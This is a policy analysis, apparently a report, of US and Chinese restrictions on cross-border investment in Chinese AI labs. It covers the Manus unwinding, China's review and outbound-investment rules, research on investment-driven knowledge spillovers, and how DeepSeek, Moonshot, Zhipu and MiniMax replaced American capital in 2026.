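China's NDRC and commerce ministry jointly review foreign investment under the Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, which took effect in 2021. The NDRC's April order did not name the law it applied, and Caixin suggests it was the Foreign Trade Law. But the order came from the office that handles security reviews, and O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) reasonably takes this as a sign that the agency relied on the 2021 measures. The law firm adds that China's controls on technology exports and data transfers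 would not have let officials reverse a change of ownership. The competition regulator could have intervened, but it would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning.

The measures cover indirect as well as direct investment in China, so they can reach a company registered abroad. Regulators look at where engineers developed the technology, who the key people are and where the data came from. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this principle "substance over form". The NDRC's order referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity, so it mattered little which company in which country held the shares. The order had no direct force in Singapore or California, but the exit bans probably helped Beijing enforce it by keeping the founders in China.

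A foreign investor has to file for review before it gains control of a Chinese business in certain sectors, including key technologies and important internet services. The review can take up to 105 working days, or about five months, and officials may extend it. They can clear the deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. They can also review deals that nobody filed, including completed ones, though O'Melveny says the Manus deal was the first completed one they ordered undone under these measures.

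According to Zhou, China's rules treat an investor with less than half the shares as having control if it can materially influence the firm's business decisions, personnel, finance or technology. An investor who could make Moonshot delay a model for outside testing, or appoint a head of security, would seem to fit that description. So an American fund that negotiated real power over safety could turn a minority stake into a "control" deal that Beijing has to review, while a fund that asked for nothing might avoid the review. Rules in both countries therefore discourage investors from asking for the rights that would give them leverage over safety.

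Chinese officials could in theory use conditional clearance to raise safety leverage, by approving a foreign stake only if the firm accepts independent safety tests. There is no sign that they have tried this.

### What regulators reportedly told the AI firms

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology firms to reject capital from the US in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Moonshot had received the instruction, and another said the same of StepFun, a Shanghai developer of large language models. Neither the agencies nor the firms responded to Bloomberg's questions.

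Regulators had "decided on" restrictions for ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes one of China's most popular chatbots, but had not necessarily told the company, according to Sultan and Lamba's corrected summary of the story for Reuters. The restrictions would stop ByteDance from approving secondary sales to American investors without permission. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells to a new one and the company receives nothing.

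If the report is accurate, China requires approval for American investment rather than banning it. How much this differs from a ban depends on how often officials approve, which nobody outside the government knows. Investors can't consult a written rule, so they have to ask. A cautious founder may turn an American fund away without asking, particularly when Chinese investors are eager to take its place.

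Regulators discussed going further that summer. In June and early July the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and others, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The meetings were mainly about whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models. One unnamed source said officials also discussed both new measures on who may fund Chinese AI startups and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. It was unclear whether any of this would take effect. The talks evidently did not stop Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3 openly at the end of July.

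At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system in which the most sensitive models could not be released publicly or could be used only in China. If Beijing adopted something similar, officials would gain far more leverage over releases than a foreign shareholder is ever likely to have. They might use it mainly to keep good models away from Americans, but they could also use it to keep a dangerous model off the internet.

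### The new rules on investment abroad

China also has a new outbound rule, the State Council's Regulations on Outbound Investment. It took effect on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) and the official question-and-answer document, Xinhua's *司法部、国家发展改革委、商务部负责人就《国务院关于对外投资的规定》答记者问* (2026). A July summary from China Money Network gives 1 June, but that is the day the government published the text. The State Council approved the rule on 17 April, ten days before the Manus order, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*, and Premier Li Qiang signed the decree on 5 May, according to the question-and-answer document. Yu Zhiguo, a lawyer interviewed by Caixin, said the text had gone through several drafts and was not a response to any single case.

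The rule applies to Chinese investors, but it can also affect American money entering China, because Chinese startups have traditionally raised foreign capital by setting up a parent company in a place like the Cayman Islands and selling shares in it. Morrison Foerster's *China’s ODI Rules Just Changed* explains that the new rule extends to individuals who live in China, including founders, and to restructurings that happen entirely offshore. The rule doesn't forbid these structures, but regulators can review any that may affect national security. They can also review later sales, so a founder who sets up a parent company abroad may need permission both to create it and to sell it. Morgan Lewis' *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) calls the rule the clearest legal basis yet for reviewing such deals, including the kind of relocation that some lawyers call a "Singapore Wash".

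Under Article 13 of the rule, Chinese investors need approval before they transfer restricted technology abroad, and sending engineers overseas or training foreigners now counts as a transfer. Violators can face fines of up to 1% of the investment, forced sales of shares and bans on investing abroad for up to three years.

These controls could hinder safety work even where an investment is legal. Suppose a foreign shareholder persuaded a Chinese developer to let a laboratory in London test an unreleased model. If the laboratory needed the weights, or help from the developer's engineers, the developer might have to apply for an export licence first. Regulators have not said how they would treat such a case. The developer could reduce the problem by letting the testers use the model remotely, but some tests need deeper access.

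### What Beijing wants

The official explanation of the outbound rule refers to protecting China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", which could justify almost any restriction. Bloomberg's sources said more specifically that the funding guidance was meant to keep American investors from taking stakes in sensitive sectors.

Most outside observers think the government's main concern is losing technology and talent. Dai Menghao, another lawyer Caixin interviewed, said American rules aim to stop capital from helping a rival's strategic industries, while Chinese rules aim to stop China from losing its technological advantages. The Manus order fits this reading well, because Meta was acquiring both the technology and the people who built it. The exit bans and the rule on sending engineers abroad also fit. Zhou adds that the government is probably also concerned about Chinese data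 moving overseas and about the apparent attempt to escape regulation by relocating.

The reported limits on ByteDance suggest that China wants to avoid foreign influence, though this motive is harder to establish. A sale of ByteDance shares between shareholders doesn't transfer engineers or source code, but it gives an American buyer a claim on the company and perhaps access to its accounts. American investors may also have to tell the US Treasury some of what they learn about a Chinese developer when they notify it of a deal. Beijing hasn't given this as a reason, though it would be an understandable one. Officials might equally want the restrictions as a bargaining chip.

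Critics of American restrictions want investors to keep a channel through which they can change how Chinese AI firms behave. But if Beijing is partly worried about foreign influence, it may be closing the channel because investors could use it that way. An American fund that openly promised to make Moonshot safer might then be less welcome than one that only wanted a profit.

The commerce ministry nevertheless objected to the American restrictions on 24 October, two days after the US Treasury proposed its flat ban. A spokesperson expressed "grave concern" and "firm opposition", according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026), called the proposal discriminatory and said China reserved the right to respond. The new outbound rule gives the ministry a legal basis to respond, because it provides for countermeasures against discriminatory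 foreign restrictions. Yet Chinese regulators had reportedly told some of the country's best AI firms to refuse the money that the US ban would block. The two positions are compatible if Beijing wants American capital in general but also wants to decide which firms may take it.

### Two bans on the same deal

A cross-border investment needs permission from both governments. If both forbid it, lifting one ban still leaves it blocked. The effect of a US restriction therefore depends on which deals China would allow without it.

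As an invented example, suppose American funds want to buy twenty stakes a year in private Chinese AI developers, and Beijing would approve two of them. A complete American ban then prevents only two deals, because the other eighteen would have failed anyway. If one investor in four would have pressed its firm on safety, the ban keeps out an average of one such investor every two years, compared with five a year if Beijing had approved everything. The benefit that supporters claim for the ban shrinks in the same proportion, because the ban denies Chinese developers the money and advice from only two investments a year.

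China had no publicly known policy of refusing American capital in AI from January 2025, when the US rule took effect, until the spring of 2026. Any deal that the rule stopped in that period might well have gone ahead without it, so those roughly fifteen months are the best period in which to look for the rule's own effect. After April 2026, it is much harder to say which government stopped a deal.

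American policy could still matter for two reasons. First, the Chinese guidance is unpublished and officials could withdraw it quickly and informally, whereas the American programme now rests on a statute. If China did withdraw its guidance, the American ban would matter a lot. Second, the two policies influence each other. Manus reportedly moved to Singapore because of American pressure, and China's restrictions were partly a reaction to what happened next. If the United States relaxed its rules, China might approve more than two of the twenty deals, either in return or because founders would have less reason to leave. It might also approve none, if its main concern is losing technology to the United States.

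### The ties that remain

The two sets of rules leave some connections in place. The table treats the funding guidance as real, although it is known only from press reports.

| Tie | United States | China | Still open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stake in a private AI developer | Depends on the firm's systems now; prohibited under the October proposal | Needs approval if the money is American | Barely |
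| Purchase of a whole AI developer | Same as above | Needs a security review, which Manus failed | Almost certainly not |
| Stake that predates the restrictions | Investor may keep it | No known general order to sell | Yes, but shrinking |
| Shares listed in Hong Kong | Allowed unless the firm is on the military-industrial list | Generally allowed for passive holders | Yes |
| Stake held by a fund from a third country | Allowed if Americans neither control the fund nor direct the deal | Outside the reported guidance; needs a review if the fund gains control | Probably |

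Old stakes carry the most influence of the surviving ties, because some came with board seats or information rights. They will provide less leverage as new funding rounds dilute them. If ByteDance can't approve sales to Americans, Americans who sell will usually have to find non-American buyers, so the American share of the company can fall but not easily rise. Restructuring may remove other holders. Bloomberg reports that StepFun is unwinding its overseas entities and bringing its capital onshore. Foreign investors who own shares in an offshore parent will presumably have to exchange or sell them.

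StepFun is doing this partly because Beijing has restricted Hong Kong listings by "red chips", Chinese businesses with a parent company registered overseas. Firms can still list in Hong Kong if they reorganise first, and Americans can then buy the shares. Morrison Foerster considers passive holders of publicly traded shares unlikely targets of the new outbound rule. The security review can cover purchases on a stock exchange, but a fund that buys 1% of a listed developer and votes once a year is unlikely to trigger it. Such a fund also has little say, and it invests after the firm has settled many of its practices.

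Funds from Europe, the Gulf or Singapore may have the best chance of getting a board seat in a private Chinese developer. The guidance, as Bloomberg described it, concerned only capital "of US origin". It is unclear whether that includes a Singapore fund that raised half its money from American pension funds, and the measures officials discussed in the summer could also restrict other foreign investors. A fund with no American partners or backers would avoid most of these difficulties.

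## Does investment carry know-how across borders?

The US and Chinese governments both act as if investment carries know-how across borders. Washington worries about what American investors teach Chinese firms, while Beijing seems to worry about what those investors learn and take home. The best-known research on such knowledge spillovers measures what investors learn from startups, whereas the US outbound rule is mainly meant to stop startups from learning from investors.

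### What investors learn

*Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) studied corporate venture capital, in which an operating company buys a stake in a startup. It identified 344 companies from 32 foreign countries that invested in American startups between 1976 and 2015, and used patents to test whether know-how reached the investors' countries. The US patent office sorts patents into technology classes, and each patent cites earlier ones that it builds on. If know-how does spread this way, inventors in the investor's country should file more patents in the startups' classes and cite more of the existing patents in those classes.

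Suppose a German carmaker buys into a Californian battery startup, becoming the first German company to invest in an American startup in that technology class. German battery patents might have increased anyway, so Akcigit and colleagues looked for a second class in which Germans had filed and cited patents at nearly the same rate over the previous five years, but in which no German company ever made such an investment. They then compared how much German patenting grew in each class over the next five years. The extra growth in the battery class is the estimated effect of the investment.

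On average, patenting in the investor's country rose 17% more in the class that received the investment than in the matched class, and citations rose 31% more. Other ways of assigning startups to classes gave increases of 12% to 20% for patents and 25% to 38% for citations. The two classes followed similar trends until the investment. The increase in patenting was 23% in classes that rely heavily on academic science and 11% in others. Converted exactly from the logarithms in the regressions, the increase was 49% for Chinese investors and 19% for the whole sample, though the Chinese deals were few and recent.

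These results are correlations and don't prove that the investments caused the increase, as Akcigit and colleagues acknowledge in a later summary, *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows* (2024). A breakthrough in batteries, for example, could lead German firms both to invest in California and to do more research at home. To check for this, the researchers also compared Germany with a similar country that had not invested in the same class, and got similar results. But neither comparison accounts for companies that had already decided to enter a field. A carmaker that hires 200 battery engineers and buys a stake in a battery startup in the same year will soon file more battery patents, even if it learns nothing from the startup.

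Citations by the investing companies themselves are more direct evidence of learning. Once a startup had patents to cite, the chance that its investor cited them in a given year rose from about 4% before the investment to nearly 8% after. However, this result had no comparison group, and a growing startup's patents probably become better known to everyone.

In *Cross-Border Property Rights and the Globalization of Innovation*, Bian, Meier and Xu (2025) studied bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors. Countries sign these treaties at different times, which let the researchers compare pairs of countries before and after signing, using 67 million patents from more than 100 patent offices. They measured whether firms patented a foreign invention in their own country, cited foreign patents or employed foreign inventors, and whether inventors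 from the two countries filed patents together. These measures rose by 25% to 40% after a treaty, Xu said in Rotman Insights Hub's *How investment treaties help ideas travel*, and joint inventions rose most.

The treaties are useful evidence because they led each country to draw more on the other's technology. But a treaty covers factories, joint ventures and acquisitions as well as venture capital, and governments often sign treaties when relations are improving for other reasons. An investment ban may also reduce the flow of ideas less than a treaty increases it, because engineers who have worked together can stay in touch after the investment ends.

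Biotechnology offers a more specific test, because Chinese investors pulled back from American startups after the 2018 reform of CFIUS. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) describes a study in which Paine compared American and Chinese biotech startups that were working on similar therapies and had the same Chinese investors. Before the reform, the Chinese startups tended to advance when their American counterparts did. Afterwards this link weakened, and the Chinese startups fell further behind.

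The obvious explanation is that the shared investors had been passing on what they learned in America. But they might instead have been funding both firms on the same schedule, and then the link would have weakened without any loss of know-how. Either way, the reform didn't hold back Chinese biotechnology as a whole. Chinese companies ran nearly a third of the world's clinical trials of the most innovative drugs in 2025, up from 5% a decade earlier, according to the think tank ITIF.

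Paine's result is also the most relevant of these to the outbound rule, because a shared investor from any country can connect two firms. An American fund with stakes in both a Californian AI developer and Moonshot could pass ideas from one to the other. How much it passed on would depend on what the Californian developer told its investors, and AI developers have good reasons to keep their best methods from a fund that also backs a rival.

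### What Americans learn from investing abroad

If investors learn from startups, an American fund that buys into a Chinese AI developer should learn something from it. A ban on outbound investment would stop that learning as well.

Qiu, in *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers*, studied the first investment by an American venture firm in each of many foreign startups between 2000 and 2017, excluding corporate investors. Qiu looked only at patents the startups had filed before the deal, which the investor could not have influenced. After the deal, the chance that someone in the United States cited such a patent in a given year rose by 3.5 percentage points, from a base of about 19%. Citations from third countries did not change, which makes it less likely that the investors had picked startups that were about to become famous anyway.

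The knowledge moved through business relationships. American startups were more likely to cite the foreign patents if their own investors had previously done deals alongside the firm that invested abroad. Startups that were merely in the same city were no more likely to cite them. Well-connected startups also filed about 10% more patents than less connected ones, and 22% more in the foreign startup's field. For example, the American firm Alta Partners invested in a Swedish drug company, Biovitrum, in 2005. Three years later, an American startup whose investors had worked with Alta before, Array BioPharma, used a chemical method that Biovitrum had patented. No other American firm cited the patent until 2014.

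Washington's ban might therefore keep some useful Chinese ideas from American startups. In AI this loss is probably modest, since the leading Chinese developers publish so much. But an investor who sits in on board meetings also learns how a company is run, including how carefully it tests its models, and these details may not appear in a technical paper.

### What startups learn from investors

There is decent evidence that venture investors bring the intangible benefits that the outbound rule is meant to withhold, at least to firms at home. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend tested this in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* using new airline routes. When a new route shortened the trip between a venture firm and a startup it had backed, the investors became more involved, and the startup became more innovative and more likely to go public or be sold successfully. The investors had already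 put their money in, so the improvement seems to have come from their attention.

That supports the rule's distinction between investors who help and investors who only provide money, but it doesn't show that the help consists of technical knowledge. An investor who visits more often may replace a weak manager or find a first big customer, and Paine's work on biotechnology suggests that foreign investors are good at finding customers. American biotech startups with Chinese investors were 22% more likely than others to register a drug trial in China, because the investors could get them into the Chinese market. An American fund could similarly help a Chinese AI firm find American customers. The extra revenue might pay for more computing power, but the fund would not have taught the firm how to train a better model.

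A thesis by Zhao compared foreign and domestic venture investors and at first found no significant difference in how much their startups innovated. Zhao pointed out that most cross-border money goes from more innovative countries to less innovative ones, so foreign investors may be starting with firms that would otherwise patent less. After Zhao corrected for this statistically, startups with foreign investors produced more patents and received more citations. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the correction being right.

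The best evidence on technical knowledge comes from shareholders in ordinary companies. In *When Capital Crosses Borders, So Does Knowledge*, Liu, Michaely and colleagues (2026) followed about 20,000 firms from 2001 to 2019. When institutions from a given country owned more of a firm, the firm cited more patents from that country. An extra 1.8 percentage points of ownership was associated with 7.6% more citations. The association held for long-term institutions and those that specialised in high technology, but not for short-term investors or those with little interest in technology.

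Liu and colleagues used an American tax reform to test whether ownership caused the citations. In 2003 the United States cut its investors' tax on dividends from firms in countries with which it had tax treaties. This gave American institutions a reason unrelated to patents to buy those firms' shares. American ownership of these firms rose by about three quarters of a percentage point more than ownership from other countries, and citations of American patents rose by roughly a tenth relative to citations of other foreign patents.

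That increase is suspiciously large, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. By the earlier estimate, three quarters of a percentage point of extra ownership should have raised citations by only about 3%. The institutions that responded to the tax cut may have been unusually helpful, or something else may have been drawing these firms closer to American technology at the same time.

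Liu and colleagues studied ordinary institutional shareholders and found signs that they brought knowledge with them. If they are right, the exemption for listed shares in the US outbound rule has a weakness. However, the pattern did not hold for China when they examined pairs of large economies separately, possibly because foreign institutions have played a limited role there, so it is hard to know whether American shareholders would pass any know-how to Zhipu or MiniMax.

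Foreign companies that operate in China have clearly had more effect. In *The Impact of FDI on Domestic Firm Innovation*, Liu and Wang (2021) studied Chinese manufacturers' patent applications from 1998 to 2007 and found that foreign direct investment, which includes foreign-owned factories, improved the number and quality of domestic firms' inventions. The benefits were much greater for firms working on similar technology than for firms in the same industry. But a foreign factory trains local engineers, some of whom later move to local firms, while a venture fund may send one partner to a meeting every few months. Meta's purchase of Manus was more like the factory, and Benchmark's stake in Manus was more like the fund.

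Investors probably teach startups something, but none of these studies shows that an American venture fund made a Chinese AI model more capable. The argument that investment restrictions would deny Chinese firms know-how depends on extrapolating from other industries and other kinds of investor.

### When do barriers pay?

Akcigit and colleagues also built a model of whether a country should restrict foreign investment in its startups. In each industry, one American firm competes with one foreign firm. Suppose the American firm is ahead, and an American entrepreneur has an idea that would improve on its technology by a fixed step. Domestic investors may fund the idea. If they don't, the foreign competitor can, if it would gain more than the investment costs. If neither pays, nobody develops the idea.

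Foreign money moves American technology forward by funding ideas that would otherwise be abandoned, but it also lets the foreign firm learn faster. Without an investment, knowledge reaches the foreign firm once every 24 months on average. An investment raises that rate by 10%, to about once every 22 months. Each time, the foreign firm usually catches up by one step, and occasionally it closes the whole gap. The foreign firm also takes half of the new startup's profits.

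The government can make foreign investment more expensive. The reason to do so, apart from lost profits, is a security cost that companies ignore when they make deals:

security cost = χ × (share of industries with foreign-backed firms)² × national output

The constant χ sets how dangerous the spillovers are. Because the share is squared, doubling foreign investment quadruples the cost. Nobody knows the right value of χ, so Akcigit and colleagues based theirs on US spending on nuclear weapons. In the five decades after the Second World War, the United States spent about 1.6% of its output on developing and deploying them, or about 2.3% including maintenance and other costs.

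In the model, the best policy is to cut barriers to foreign investment by 52% if the security cost is 1.6% of output, but to raise them if it is 2.3%. At today's American output of a little over $30 trillion, those costs are roughly $500 billion and $700 billion a year. Akcigit and colleagues consider 2.3% a high bar and conclude that most estimates favour attracting more foreign money. Paine and colleagues put more weight on how much the answer depends on a number that is so hard to measure. Their reading is more useful for AI, because estimates of the possible harm vary by far more than the gap between 1.6% and 2.3%.

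The model also fits the outbound rule badly. In it, only the firm that is behind invests abroad, so it doesn't cover an American investor in a less advanced Chinese developer. Its main argument for openness is that foreign money funds American ideas that nobody else will pay for, but an American fund that invests in Moonshot is funding Chinese ideas. The United States gets a financial return and perhaps some of the learning that Qiu found. These benefits are probably smaller than those of inbound investment, so a smaller security harm might justify an outbound barrier. The barrier would still have to prevent a meaningful amount of learning, which depends on how much Chinese firms can learn without American investors.

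### Know-how that travels without investors

An investment adds less when more knowledge already crosses the border without it. In the model, investment speeds up the flow of ideas to competitors by 10%, which shortens a 24-month wait by about two months. If ideas reached competitors every six months instead, the same increase would save them little more than two weeks.

Ideas in AI seem to spread quickly. A developer can read its competitors' papers, which often describe how they built a model and what they tried. If a competitor publishes a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, the developer can download the model and study it. It can also use distillation, training its own model on a stronger model's answers, to copy some of the stronger model's abilities without learning how its makers produced them. And it can hire people who have worked for other developers.

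Hiring may matter most, because it transfers knowledge that the other methods leave out. Open weights don't reveal the training data or the experiments that failed, and a paper rarely explains how to keep a training run going when thousands of chips are breaking down, but an engineer who has done it can. Paine and colleagues argue that restricting investment brings little benefit if skilled people freely carry know-how across borders. China's exit bans and its new controls on sending engineers abroad suggest that Beijing takes this route seriously, although those measures keep knowledge in China and do not affect what Chinese firms learn from Americans.

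Firms can also buy know-how without buying shares. In biotechnology, companies announced $43 billion of licensing agreements with Chinese firms in the first five months of 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). If governments restrict equity but not contracts, some of the same knowledge will still move through contracts. For AI firms, the equivalent is an agreement to build products together or share engineering work.

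Supporters of the outbound rule could answer that investors help firms use knowledge that is already public. An experienced adviser may, for example, help a startup decide which of many papers to take seriously. This is plausible for a young company with five employees, but less so for Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose own researchers are likely to understand the papers far better than a venture partner.

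How much know-how an investment carries should depend heavily on the type of American investor. Most venture partners know how to build a company, but they could not tell a leading developer how to improve its next model. A chip designer or a competing AI developer might be able to. The US rule proposed in October would apply the same prohibition on buying into a private Chinese developer to a general venture fund and a company with its own AI laboratory. A narrower ban on corporate investors would target the firms with the most to teach, though the government would have to watch for companies that invested through an ordinary fund.

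Cutting American venture investment probably denies the leading Chinese developers very little technical know-how. It may deny smaller firms more, since they have fewer experienced people and fewer contacts abroad.

### Could safety know-how travel the same way?

Making AI safer also takes know-how, such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and how to stop an employee from stealing the weights. Companies rarely patent such practices, so patent studies can't show whether investors pass them on.

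Liu and colleagues concluded that investors spread knowledge when they have access to it and a reason to share it. Many American venture funds would lack both. They have seldom run a safety test, and a fund that hopes to sell its stake at a profit in a few years may not want to slow a release. A company with its own AI laboratory, such as Meta, could teach much more.

Much of this knowledge is also public. Western developers publish safety policies and descriptions of their tests, and a Chinese developer can read them whoever its shareholders are. This openness makes an investment ban a weak form of denial, but it also limits how much safety know-how a ban cuts off.

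However, demand for the two kinds of knowledge differs. A developer will look for a faster training method because it needs one to compete. It has less reason to look for a better test of whether its model is dangerous, particularly if a bad result would delay a launch. An investor who had seen such a test at another firm could ask why the developer doesn't use it, and that question might matter more than any technical explanation.

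Some safety know-how is risky to share. The best way to find out whether a model can write dangerous malware is to get it to do so, and the same technique would help someone who wanted the malware. Know-how about protecting weights from theft is less risky to share. It helps a Chinese developer keep its secrets, but it also makes it harder for criminals to steal a model the developer has decided not to release.

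Safety specialists can teach a company any of this without owning part of it. The outbound rule covers investments, so it doesn't by itself stop an American researcher from explaining a test at a conference or an outside laboratory from testing a Chinese model for a fee. Export controls might still apply to some of that work, and the developer would have to want the help.

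## Does other money replace what is cut off?

Plentiful replacement capital makes it less likely that restrictions slow Chinese labs or destroy a valuable channel of influence. A lab with other eager backers loses little when one investor leaves, and it would have conceded little to keep that investor.

### How much American money was there?

Crunchbase, a commercial database of startup funding, lists 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, and 167 American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17%. Those 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in those years.

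The 37% is an upper bound on what these investors put in, because it counts the full value of every round that an American joined. Such a count would include all $75 million of Manus's 2025 round, for example, although Benchmark supplied only part of it. Nobody knows what fraction the Americans typically supplied. If it was a third on average, they supplied about 12% of the money Chinese AI companies raised. But deal databases normally list the fund that invested and not its backers, so they omit American pension money that reached startups through Chinese managers.

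Funding rounds with an American investor averaged about $100 million, compared with $37 million for the rest. American investors may have helped companies raise more, or they may have joined companies that were already popular. Even then, Chinese investors were the main source of money, and Chinese investors alone funded 92% of the deals that had no American investor.

These figures don't cover 2025 and 2026. The nearest equivalent for those years is the US Treasury's count of about 100 notifications in 21 months, or about 57 a year. The earlier average was also 57 deals a year, but the match is mostly luck, since the Treasury's count includes semiconductor deals and leaves out AI deals too small or harmless to report. Still, the count suggests that American investment didn't stop when the outbound rule took effect. It doesn't measure the amount of money invested, which has changed most since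 2021.

### When replacement fails

The best evidence that other investors don't always fill the gap comes from the United States. After the 2018 reform of CFIUS, known as FIRRMA, foreign investors had to file with the government before buying into startups that worked on critical technologies in 27 industries. Paine and colleagues describe Paine's comparison of those industries with others that the reform didn't affect. Chinese venture firms backed about 39% fewer startups in the affected industries, and the total number of startups there that received venture funding fell by about 10%.

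The second number is larger than the Chinese withdrawal alone can explain. Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds in these industries. If they withdrew from 39% of those, and all the rounds they left then collapsed, the total should have fallen by about 4%. The other six percentage points must have come from startups that other investors would normally have funded.

Part of the explanation is that venture firms invest in groups. American firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in American startups by about 29%, compared with what they invested abroad. The cut was larger for firms that had worked with Chinese partners more often. A fund that relied on a Chinese partner for access to the Chinese market, or to share the cost of later rounds, apparently didn't simply replace that partner.

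Startups that already had Chinese backers also struggled to raise their next round, especially if their last round was long ago. A new investor can't easily tell whether a Chinese backer left because of the law or because the company is doing badly. In biotechnology, startups that had taken Chinese money became more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to other companies. The effect was strongest where the Chinese investor had led the round and where the drug was risky.

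Paine found that total funding in the affected American industries fell about two and a half times as much as the direct loss of Chinese investors could explain. If the same ratio held in China, losing all the American investors who used to take part in 17% of its AI deals would cut the number of funded AI startups there by more than 40%.

There are good reasons not to expect that. The Chinese government wants its AI companies to have money and can supply it, whereas the US government had no comparable programme for startups that lost Chinese backers. The leading Chinese labs are also famous, so an investor who looks at DeepSeek doesn't have to guess why somebody else left. But a lesser-known startup's position is much closer to that of Paine's companies. American investors made 91% of their Chinese AI deals at venture stages, including the earliest, where a well-known shareholder does most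 to reassure the next investor.

The case of Kateeva, an American company that made printers for display screens, suggests that replacement also depends on what local investors like to fund. American venture firms backed Kateeva early on, but by the mid-2010s they preferred software and didn't want to pay for factories. Kateeva raised $88 million in 2016 in a round led by Chinese investors, including two large display manufacturers, and much of its technology seems to have ended up in China. A ban on the Chinese money might have kept the technology in America, but might equally have killed the company, because domestic investors had already had the chance to fund it. Chinese AI labs are in the opposite position, because almost every large company in China wants to invest in them.

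### Who pays for the leading Chinese labs?

DeepSeek is the clearest example. It raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors in its second round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) summarised in Chinese. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) gives the founder's contribution and some others for the first round. The amounts below are in billions of yuan.

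| Investor | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, the founder | about 20 | none reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| The national AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| Other state-owned investors, such as China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life | none reported | about 27 |
| Monolith, a Beijing venture firm | 3 | 7.5 |
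| Whole round | more than 50 | 105.5 |

These figures come from a leak, but company registration records support them. Yicai Global found that Tencent and funds backed by CATL each contributed about 9.6% of the second round's 105.5 billion yuan, or about 10 billion yuan each. No American fund appears among the named investors. The new shareholders hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, which values the company at about $92 billion.

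State-owned investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, up from 2% of the first. Across both rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money and state investors about 19%. DeepSeek is therefore not mainly state-funded, though the state's share is growing quickly. DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, according to China Money Network. The listing would give it access to more domestic money.

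Moonshot has raised money almost as easily. Its valuation rose from $4.3 billion in December 2025 to $30 billion the following June, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (2026). In May it was about to close a $2 billion round, and the $3.5 billion round followed in July. By the end of July it was approaching investors again, at a $50 billion valuation. If the press reports of the April guidance are right, American capital needed Beijing's approval while Moonshot was raising these rounds, so the guidance evidently didn't deter other investors.

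Zhipu and MiniMax have raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange instead. DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO* reports that MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in January. Of this, $350 million came from cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a listing opens to the public. The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026) names Alibaba, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, International Data Group, Perseverance Asset Management and South Korea's Mirae among them. The Abu Dhabi fund is the clearest case of Gulf money in a leading Chinese lab, although it contributed only part of the $350 million.

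In July MiniMax raised a further HK$16 billion, or about $2 billion. Davis Polk's *MiniMax concurrent HK$16.04 billion placement of shares and convertible bonds* gives the split as HK$9.54 billion of new shares and HK$6.5 billion of convertible bonds, which pay no interest because holders can exchange them for shares. More than a hundred institutions placed orders for seven times what MiniMax was selling, as 陈 (2026) reported in *百余家机构参与，7倍认购覆盖！MiniMax完成160亿港元融资*. They included sovereign funds, and the sale reached buyers in Europe and the United States as well as Asia. The outbound rule exempts listed shares, so some of the money that replaces American venture capital may also be American.

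Zhipu raised even more, about $9 billion in total. It sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares in July, according to TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026), and raised a further HK$39.3 billion in September, according to Caixin's *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资* (2026). The second sale came only days after an American government advisory named the company, according to Dina's *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds* (2026). Zhipu has disclosed that it sold the September shares to at least six independent buyers, but has not named them.

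If Moonshot's May round closed as planned, these four labs raised about $40 billion between January and October 2026, including roughly $3 billion of Liang's own money. That is about as much as the full value of all Chinese AI deals with an American participant from 2015 to 2021. Other money did replace American money for the leading labs, at least in 2026.

Some of this money could disappear quickly. Zhipu's $3 billion of bonds fall due in 2027, and if its share price is low then, the holders will want cash instead of shares. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than it had planned partly in case an AI bubble bursts. Replacement capital would be much harder to raise in a downturn than it has been in 2026.

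### Money without introductions

New investors can replace a departing investor's money without replacing its contacts. Pan, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Contesting coercion*, used interviews and case studies to study the departure of American private equity and venture firms from China. Government-guided funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, filled part of the funding gap but did not take over what Pan and colleagues call the brokerage role. In that role, an American venture firm could introduce a Chinese startup to foreign customers, engineers and research partners, bring over business models that had worked in California, and prepare the company for a listing in New York.

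This partly supports the US Treasury's theory that investors' help matters more than their cash. But the study predates the enormous funding rounds of 2026, and it covers Chinese technology companies in general. A lab like DeepSeek is already known abroad for its models, so it doesn't need a venture firm to make it known there.

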